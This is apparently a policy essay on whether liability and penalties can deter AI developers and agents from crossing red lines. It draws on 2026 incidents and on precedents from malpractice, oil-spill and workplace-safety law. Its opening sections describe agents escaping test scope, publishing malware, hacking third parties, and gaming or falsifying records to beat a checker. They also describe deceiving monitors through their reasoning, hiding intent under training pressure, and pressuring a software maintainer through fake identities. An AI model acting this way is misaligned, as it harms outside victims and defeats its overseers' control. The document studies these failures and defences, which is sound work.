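Anthropic had four incidents of its own, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. In each case, a Claude model was told it had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the connection had been left open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise.

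Anthropic and OpenAI both went back afterwards to test what would have made a difference.

| Precaution | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and surrounding software of a public product | OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks | The tendency could fall more than 100-fold |
| A notice that access is forbidden | Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident with the notice added | The model engaged with the real company in 23% of replays instead of 69% |
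| A direct instruction not to access the system | The same replay, with a note from the operator | 0% |
| More training on respecting limits | Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from the same midpoint | Biased reasoning scored 2.8 out of 10 on average, against 4.1 for the released model |

These are large effects from fairly ordinary measures, but the developers ran the tests themselves, and OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary. If a 100-fold reduction had applied to the number of agents in the attack on Hugging Face, seven would have joined instead of 700, and seven might have been enough. One agent found the first working credentials and the first way into the company's data, and another was the first to run commands on its servers.

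Before any test went wrong, Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5 that it had produced during training. Only one had practised on tasks designed to teach a model to respect boundaries, such as an impossible task that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on the company's safety tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now calls the choice "a mistake stemming from imperfect information."

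Penalties are meant to influence decisions like this one, in which a developer gave up some safety for a better product. But it is hard to say whether the decision was negligent, because the warning sign was weak and Anthropic had some evidence that the boundary training made models lazy. A court that judged the decision by its consequences would be using knowledge that the company lacked at the time.

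The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides the only figures here that include the total number of runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that it ran a hacking test 122 times between July 25 and 28, and that ten of the runs contained a total of 19 unauthorized actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two across its 35. If the two models faced similar tasks, a gap that wide suggests that a developer's training greatly affects how often a model takes unauthorized actions.

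Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without the usual safeguards against hacking. A misconfiguration also left some agents with tasks that had no permitted solution, but the institute did not think this fully explained the results, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. So a government laboratory whose job is to test AI safely also had agents act against real people and systems. Treating every such event as proof of carelessness would mean judging Britain's own institute careless.

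### What developers say they cannot yet control

To see whether its newer models were safer, Anthropic recreated the situation behind the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, it counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs. Of the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

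These percentages don't predict how often the models would misbehave in normal use. An automated tester was trying to provoke them, and the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they correctly stated in their reasoning that the environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had incorrectly stated the same thing in its reasoning during the real incident. In a simpler simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's current models attacked, but a version of an older model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38 percent of runs.

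The company could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behavior, and its tests before release had not revealed the problem. It calls making extremely powerful models reliably safe "an unsolved technical challenge." Lemieux and Abouzeid quote a similar admission from OpenAI that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer." According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and researchers expect that better security alone won't prevent more incidents.

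A developer facing a lawsuit has an obvious reason to say that nobody could have controlled its model. I would still take these statements seriously if they didn't blur two kinds of control.

No developer can yet guarantee how a model will behave when a task goes wrong, but each developer decides which systems the model can access and whether it runs at all. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack on July 25. A penalty can influence whether a developer keeps a model disconnected or runs it at all, even when nobody knows how to make the model reliable.

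But isolated agents can't do work that requires the internet, such as the research the agent in Australia's Medicare portal was doing. Anthropic thinks the behavior in its incidents is unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything. The Medicare case is a reason to doubt this. So is a finding by the research laboratory Transluce, summarized by Lemieux and Abouzeid, that agents on ordinary data-gathering tasks probed data providers' websites for weaknesses after their normal requests had failed.

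### How well can anyone tell?

A law that spares careful developers needs someone who can tell whether a developer was careful, and confirming that a safeguard exists is not enough. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the records of three of its incidents. The monitor would have flagged two of them, but probably not the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three. It marked only about 1 percent of that model's actions as problematic, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the figure rose to about 50 percent.

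One of the two successes was partly luck, since the monitor would probably have missed that incident too if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. Newer monitors, which Anthropic built to stop models from escaping their test environments, caught the behavior reliably. An inspector who only checked that a company had monitoring could not have told the older monitors from the newer ones.

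Even the developer may take a long time to understand an incident. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and on July 30 reported three incidents, which it described as closer to operational failures than model failures. It later found a fourth and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A court relying on the July account would have blamed the test environment and overlooked the training.

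Outside investigators face a different problem: the amount of material. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

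### Can a threat deter the model itself?

If a model weighs gains against losses, perhaps a government could deter the model itself instead of its developer. The legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor proposed something close to this in *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024). Their example is an AI trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. Nobody can sensibly blame the agent, but they argue that it can still respond to a sanction if its calculations count the sanction as a loss. The basic condition for deterrence, *p* × *C* > *G*, then applies to the agent, with the profit from manipulation as *G*.

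The proposal suits a trading agent because its goal is an amount of money, from which a programmer can subtract a fine. Developers don't write out a language model's goals like this. They train it by rewarding some results and penalizing others, and they often cannot say exactly what it has learned. A foreign government has no access to that training, so any sanction on the model has to go through its developer, as one more precaution that the developer may or may not take.

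The Hugging Face attack also shows how a model can respond to a threatened penalty. Under their instructions, the agents would fail if they got the hidden text by any route other than the specified flaw. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the right text without the flaw. They held back from using this method because they expected a checker to read the record of their work and disqualify them. So the threat influenced them, but they kept trying to cheat. They looked for ways to falsify the record and broke into Hugging Face for clues about how the checker worked.

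OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have cheated successfully by handing in the text. Jervis argued that deterring a government depends on its own estimate of the penalty. The same applied here, where the expectation of a penalty that didn't exist helped turn cheating on a test into an attack on another company.

Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that classical deterrence has no counterpart in these incidents because it requires an offender that anticipates a sanction, but the expected disqualification looks very much like a sanction. Their other suggestion, "restrictive deterrence", fits better. Criminologists use the term for cases in which offenders respond to a threat by changing how they offend, as drug dealers do when they learn to spot undercover police.

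The threat also came with no assurance that agents who complied would avoid the penalty. An agent with an impossible task would fail whether it obeyed the rules or cheated and got caught. In the condition (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*, the chance *q* of suffering the penalty despite complying was therefore 100 percent. Since *p* cannot exceed 100 percent, no penalty, however large, could have made honesty the better choice. Some agents already expected disqualification because they had seen the hidden text, and other agents urged them to take on risky experiments since they had nothing left to lose.

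Developers can provide the missing assurance by rewarding an agent that stops and reports that a task is impossible. Anthropic's boundary training does this, and according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI now rewards safe stopping too. This is probably more promising than a heavier penalty because it removes the reason to cheat.

Penalties can also make misbehavior harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read its reasoning and penalized it for any sign that it intended to cheat. Mild pressure helped, but under stronger pressure the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer mentioned it. Anthropic has since reported that similar pressure in several training runs "substantially damaged" its ability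 to monitor one line of models.

This is a serious objection to sanctions on models, because their reasoning is one of the main things that monitors rely on. But it doesn't apply to every penalty, since a developer can penalize what a model does and leave its reasoning alone, which keeps the reasoning useful as evidence. The developer then has to catch the misbehavior by other means, and a model that cheats undetected still earns a reward.

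### Defences that don't need to dissuade anyone

A defence that holds will stop even an agent that nothing could discourage. Nor does the defender need to know who is attacking. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13, a week before anyone had traced them to OpenAI. (Most of them had already stopped by then. A large share of the agents shut down at the same moment early on July 12, and the METR and Redwood researchers don't know why.)

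Hugging Face's defences had failed earlier. The agents found some of its users' credentials on the public internet. Its security software connected the first signals and detected an attack, but gave the alert too low a priority to summon the staff on call. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* offers defenders old lessons, such as isolating anything that runs code and watching the credentials that let an intruder go further.

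Defences must now survive many more attempts. Suppose a company has three independent defences and each stops nine attempts in ten. Only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, which is good protection against a single intruder. But if 700 agents that share a message board make one attempt each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 50 percent, and one success is enough for all of them. A fourth defence of the same quality would reduce that chance to about 7 percent. The defences have to be independent, however, because if they all share a weakness, agents that find it can get past all of them at once.

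A persistent agent may look for another way to attack after one of its actions is blocked. Anthropic replayed its incidents with a program that blocks dangerous actions. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. In a third incident, the program would have stopped only 7 percent of an internal research model's actions, perhaps because the attack looked so much like a legitimate exercise. Blocking works best when somebody also notices the blocked attempts and ends the run.

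In the British tests, people were the last defence. One agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In another case, a member of the public ran an agent's code only inside a sealed-off environment, where it could do no damage. Neither person had to threaten anyone or work out whether a person, a company or a government was behind the code.

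A government can strengthen its own systems in the same way without asking for another country's cooperation. In June 2026 the Australian statistics agency kept its non-public data out of an agent's reach without any influence over OpenAI's training or monitoring. The possible victims have to pay for such defences, though, and they include software maintainers who often work unpaid. A developer that saves money by monitoring its agents poorly does not pay for the extra defences that everyone else then needs.

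## Hospitals, oil tankers and workplaces: does liability make organizations more careful?

Liability law makes organizations pay for some of the harm they cause others, even if nobody wanted that harm. A hospital doesn't choose a surgeon's mistake, but it chooses how many nurses to put on the ward, and the prospect of a large payment may affect that choice. AI developers are in a similar position when their agents cross red lines that nobody chose to cross, so the record of liability in older industries is some of the best evidence on whether threats can make developers careful.

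### What a precaution is worth

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. When the case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, reached a federal appeals court in 1947, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. Because the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic, Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours.

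John Prather Brown turned Hand's rule into a formal model in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). Few precautions eliminate a risk entirely, so in his model a court should compare the extra cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. The legal economist Steven Shavell then worked out how companies respond to different rules. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, summarize one of his models. A firm spends *e* on care, and an accident that does damage *D* happens with probability *p*(*e*), which falls as spending rises, though by less with each extra dollar. A firm that has to pay for all the damage minimizes

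*e* + *p*(*e*) × *D*

A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes keeps spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected damage. Society would want the same amount of care, because the firm's costs include everyone's losses.

Suppose a crossing by an AI agent would do $1 billion of harm, and precautions costing $6 million a year would cut its yearly chance from 2 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million. Because the precautions cost less than the $10 million of expected harm they prevent each year, a developer that skips them is negligent under Hand's rule.

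Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. A developer that is sure to pay in full will still take these precautions, because the earlier condition (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G* holds with *p* at 2 percent, *q* at 1 percent, *C* at $1 billion and *G* at $6 million. The careful developer has no assurance in the strict sense, since it still runs a 1 percent risk of paying $1 billion, but the threat works because care halves that risk and so lowers the expected payment by $10 million, which is more than *G*.

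### Catching the developer and collecting the money

Now suppose that victims trace only 30 percent of crossings to the developer. The precautions would then reduce its expected payments from $6 million a year to $3 million. That saves the developer only $3 million, so it doesn't spend $6 million on the precautions.

Raising the penalty above $2 billion per crossing makes the precautions worth buying again. The textbook remedy is to divide the harm by the chance of getting caught, which gives a penalty of $3.33 billion and restores the full $10 million saving.

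Another developer always gets caught but has only $400 million in assets, so a crossing would bankrupt it but couldn't cost it more than that. The precautions reduce its expected payments from $8 million to $4 million, so it doesn't buy them either. Raising the penalty wouldn't change this, because the developer would pay $400 million whether the court ordered $1 billion or $1 trillion. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and Shavell analyzed its incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

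Raising penalties to make up for poor detection also makes more firms judgment-proof. A developer worth $1.5 billion could pay for the whole $1 billion harm. But if it is caught only 30 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion, which it can't pay. Taking the precautions then reduces its expected penalty by at most $4.5 million.

### Negligence compared with strict liability

Under negligence liability, a developer that took the required care pays nothing, so taking precautions eliminates its entire expected payment instead of half of it.

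| Developer | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence liability |
|---|---|---|
| Sure to pay in full | $10 million | $20 million |
| Caught 30% of the time | $3 million | $6 million |
| Has $400 million in assets | $4 million | $8 million |

Since the precautions cost $6 million, negligence liability would make even the $400 million developer careful, and the developer that often escapes detection would break even. Australia is considering a failure-to-prevent offence that would work similarly.

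The advantage depends on courts being able to recognize care. If verdicts were no better than a coin toss, a developer able to pay in full would expect to pay $10 million a year if it was careless and $5 million if it was careful. That $5 million saving is half of what strict liability would provide, and too small to make care worthwhile. Alberini and Austin suggest that a legislature may choose strict liability when it thinks officials would struggle to define or prove negligence.

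Another weakness of negligence liability, described in Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), is that it influences how carefully a company does something but not how much of it the company does. Suppose a set of agent runs earns a developer $14 million a year, the precautions cost $6 million, and the remaining expected harm is $10 million. Society would be better off without the runs, but under negligence liability a developer that takes the precautions doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability it would pay for that harm too, so it would expect to lose $2 million and would cancel the runs. Some treaties also apply strict liability between states.

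### Malpractice suits and patients

The most evidence comes from American hospitals, and most of it is discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether patients fare better where doctors face a greater risk of lawsuits. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no connection and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a connection. In obstetrics, nine studies found no connection and seven found limited evidence of one.

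Part of the explanation is that malpractice suits do a poor job of separating careless doctors from careful ones. Localio and colleagues (1991) matched the records of about 30,000 patients in New York hospitals with malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, but only eight of those 280 had filed a claim. In another 39 claims, the reviewers had found no negligent injury in the patient's records. Insurance weakens the threat further, since insurers pay nearly all awards and base premiums more on specialty and location than on the doctor's own record.

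Doctors also seem to know little about the threat. According to *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), the editorial that accompanied the review, their understanding of the law is incomplete and doesn't reflect real differences in their risk of being sued. The editorial also criticized the review for grouping subtle changes in state law with very different measures, such as insurance premiums, which may have hidden real effects. Most of the studies compare more liability with less, so they can't show what would happen without any liability.

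American soldiers on active duty could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, but their families could. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this difference to study the effects of liability, and found that patients who couldn't sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care, measured by cost, with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests that liability mostly led to defensive medicine, the ordering of unnecessary services out of fear of a lawsuit. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists defensive medicine among the possible causes of rising American health costs. AI developers could similarly respond to liability by writing longer safety documents and giving users more warnings, which do nothing to restrain an agent.

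Two other studies are more encouraging. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. After the caps, preventable complications such as infections and surgical errors gradually increased in these states' hospitals compared with those in other states. Safety declined broadly, including in kinds of care that rarely lead to lawsuits, which could mean that hospitals spent less on safety in general.

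Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied the legal standard instead of the size of awards. Courts in many states used to judge doctors by the customs of local doctors, and some states later switched to national standards. The quality of treatment seemed to improve where the change required more of doctors, but it didn't fall where the new rules accepted lower-quality care. Caps on damages made no visible difference, according to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the paper. The finding on caps conflicts with Zabinski and Black's, and nobody has fully resolved the disagreement. But if Frakes and Jena are right, telling AI developers which precautions the law expects may do more to prevent red-line crossings than raising the penalty.

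### Tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required double hulls, phased in over two decades, and made shipowners liable for up to $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was greater. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons, the limit was $120 million. Grossly negligent owners faced unlimited liability.

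Spills then fell sharply. According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), American waters had no tanker or barge spill of more than a million gallons between 1991 and 1995, the first comparable period without one since records began in 1973. The new hulls can't explain this, because the first compulsory retirements of old ships came only in 1995. The council attributed the drop partly to owners' fear of what a spill would cost them, but also to stricter inspections by ports, ship classification societies and the companies that charter tankers.

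Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to measure the effect of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 with data from 1976 to 2004. After allowing for oil traffic, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil, they estimated that the Act's measures other than double hulls reduced the annual number of spills of more than 10,000 gallons by about 63 percent. For 2004, their model predicted 26 such spills if Congress had never passed the Act, compared with the five that occurred.

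That estimate needs caution because the model represents the Act with a variable that switches on in 1991, which also picks up everything else that changed around then, including the inspections and the memory of the Exxon Valdez. The prediction of 26 spills is extrapolated from only 15 years of data, during which spills were already declining. PWSRCAC's *Double hull tanker review*, from a citizens' council that monitors oil shipping in Alaska's Prince William Sound, also describes a general decline in tanker spillage. ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation, counted about 25 large spills a year worldwide in the 1970s and about eight in the 1990s, mostly where the American law did not apply. Liability probably helped reduce spills, but nobody can say by how much.

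Homan and Steiner also found, in most versions of their model, that large spills were rarer when oil was expensive. An owner loses more when valuable cargo leaks, so part of the reason to be careful is the harm an accident does to whoever causes it.

Some owners had other ways to reduce their exposure to liability. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM*, published soon after the Act passed, reported that owners worldwide were looking for ways to shield themselves, some of which industry officials thought could lead to more spills. The National Research Council later found that some major oil companies had left the tanker business, largely to avoid liability. Independent owners carried more of the oil as a result.

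### Small firms and toxic spills

In 1973 the American company Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two former Allied employees. The firm contaminated its plant, the surrounding air and the James River in Virginia. Regulators fined it $3.8 million. Alberini and Austin report that the firm was worth $32 by then and never paid the fine.

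The number of American states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while the others required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin found that strict liability was associated with roughly half as many injuries from chemical spills, once they corrected for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. Without that correction, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. The correction relies partly on past spills, which may affect later spills directly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

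They also found that where the law required proof of negligence, states with more large manufacturing plants had more injuries. Under strict liability that connection disappeared, and injuries instead rose with the number of plants that had 20 or fewer employees. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) found that small firms caused a disproportionate number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability. Companies may have moved dangerous work to firms that couldn't pay, as Allied Chemical did, or small firms may have specialized in it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

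Later research provides better evidence that liability makes organizations more careful. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to provide financial guarantees that they could pay for environmental damage. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell, while most large producers carried on as before. One remedy for companies' inability to pay is therefore to make them prove, before they start operating, that they can pay.

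### Inspectors and combined threats

Inspections offer the clearest evidence because governments sometimes choose whom to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar uninspected ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5 percent and their cost fell by 26 percent. The Department of Labor rated the evidence as only moderate because the researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves.

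Costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of reported injuries, which suggests that companies didn't just report fewer injuries. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would have raised the average cost of those still reported.

A larger federal trial found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes 13,251 dangerous workplaces that entered a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Those selected had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later estimated that each inspection under the program prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. The first estimate may have been lower partly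 because inspectors eventually visited many of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. With better targeting, the same number of inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2019) compared workplaces just above and below the injury rate that triggered an inspection and also found that inspections reduced serious cases.

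Inspectors can advise as well as punish, so these results alone don't show that fear of punishment caused them. Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on enforcement and found strong evidence that inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries, but none that inspections without penalties did. Publicity can extend the effect to companies that no inspector visits. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson estimated that one press release about a company's safety violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. The leading AI developers are few and watch each other closely, so news of a penalty would reach all of them within hours.

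Research on corporate crime in general is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a Campbell Collaboration review, reports 25 average effects of laws, punishments and regulation. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Punishment alone had no consistent effect, while combinations of measures had a small but consistent one. Older and less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence, which suggests the true effects are smaller still. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) again found consistent results only for combinations.

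The workplace studies support the earlier argument for inspecting AI developers instead of waiting to punish crossings. But an inspector can more easily see that a machine has no guard than that a monitor for AI agents doesn't work.

### Rare harms and unsettled standards

A hospital treats thousands of patients a year and can learn from its mistakes, but the developer in the worked example has only a 2 percent yearly chance of a billion-dollar crossing if it takes no precautions. A manager who stays for five years has a 90 percent chance of never seeing a crossing without the precautions and a 95 percent chance with them. The manager would therefore rarely learn from experience that the precautions work, but would see their $6 million cost in every budget.

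Smaller incidents are more frequent, but the payments may be tiny, as they would be for the Medicare intrusion.

The standard of care for AI is also less settled than in medicine. Courts have traditionally let doctors set their own standard through professional custom, and if they did the same for AI, a handful of competing developers would decide how careful they had to be. Learned Hand rejected this approach for shipping in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. A court could reason the same way about monitoring AI agents, but it would need to know which monitors work, and developers are still finding that out.

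Lawmakers have begun to settle some of this. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made a developer's fault easier to prove. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, holds makers of defective software liable without proof of fault. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

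This partly solves the problem that developers hold nearly all the evidence. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for injuries and for damage to private property and data, so neither Hugging Face nor an Australian agency could use it. In most member states, a producer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Developers who call reliable control an unsolved problem could readily use that defense.

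When the standard is vague and lawsuits are likely, as in computer security, the fear of being sued can make it harder for companies to learn how to prevent the next breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. Lawyers often took charge of the investigation of a breach to keep its findings confidential, and some told the technical experts not to put their recommendations in writing.

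Lawsuits can also reveal facts. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* describes research in which hospital risk managers used malpractice claims to find problems on their wards, although the claims were weak and often misleading signals. The managers may have overestimated the claims' usefulness, but a lawsuit against an AI developer could similarly reveal records that no one outside the company has seen.

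### Paying for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should hold developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable. When a system does modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the risk it created. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

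Suppose a careless practice creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that an AI system will do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but no developer could pay $1 trillion, and there might be no functioning court to order payment. The same practice also creates a 10 percent chance each year of a minor break-in that costs the victim $1 million. Precautions costing $6 million would reduce both risks by 80 percent. If the developer has to pay only for the victim's loss, the precautions save it $80,000 a year, far less than they cost. If a court adds $100 million to the damages for each minor break-in, they save about $8.1 million a year and the developer buys them.

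The proposal penalizes incidents common enough to affect a company's plans, and makes the company pay while it still can. It depends on measures that prevent small incidents also reducing the risk of a catastrophe. If a $1 million filter prevented the minor break-ins without reducing that risk, the developer would buy only the filter. Weil would therefore make awards larger where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. He accepts that his approach can't address a catastrophe with no smaller incidents before it.

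American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages of 100 times the actual harm, as in the example. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the harm would be constitutional. A decade earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, it had upheld $10 million for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and most people a catastrophe would have hurt would be outside a case about a near miss.

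Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, when experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands. Dean Ball doubts that courts are the right place to set rules for AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), he proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers, who would in return be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would settle the standard of care in advance, but it would also remove part of the threat of liability, and the certifiers would compete for the developers' business.

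Awards of $100 million, like other heavy penalties for crossings, could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, unless courts awarded much less for incidents that developers reported promptly.

### Who could guarantee payment?

The leading developers could pay for most of the harms so far, but others couldn't, such as small companies that modify freely available models and contractors that build and run tests. If only whoever ran the test were liable, a developer could reduce its own liability by leaving the most dangerous work to a small firm, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone. Holding the developer liable as well would prevent this.

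Weil also wants to require liability insurance, which would have a similar effect to the Texas guarantees. An insurer that expects to pay for a crossing has a reason to check the developer's precautions and charge more for poor ones. But insurers can set a sensible price only if they can estimate the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are pessimistic because insurance against cyber attacks has done little to improve security. Insurers didn't have good data on which safeguards reduced losses, and competition for customers made it hard to demand much of them.

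American nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, they have to buy insurance for their own sites, and if an accident costs more than this covers, every operator has to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor, which creates a pool of roughly $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial stake in its competitors' safety, and since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 the operators have run an institute that inspects their plants. A similar pool for AI would require developers to open their training and monitoring records to reviewers who answer to their rivals. It would also leave out any developer whose home government didn't make it join.

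## Accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons

Liability requires a court that can enforce compensation, and no court could have forced Moscow to pay for an American city that a Soviet missile had destroyed by mistake. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on threats of punishment for their survival. Each also had thousands of nuclear weapons that might detonate or be launched without an order from its leaders. In an accident, such as a bomb detonating in a plane crash, nobody decides to use the weapon, whereas in an unauthorized launch an officer makes that decision without the government's approval.

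### From Iklé's study to Goldsboro

In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working mainly for the US Air Force, studied both dangers with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky. According to Wellerstein's summary (2018), their memorandum, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing in the wrong circumstances. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé later recalled that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might have access to a weapon. He wrote that deterrence "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman."

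The danger was growing because the weapons had changed. Early American bombs kept their nuclear material in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted only when preparing to use the bomb. The "sealed-pit" weapons of the late 1950s had the material built in, which made them much quicker to use but made their safety depend on electrical switches.

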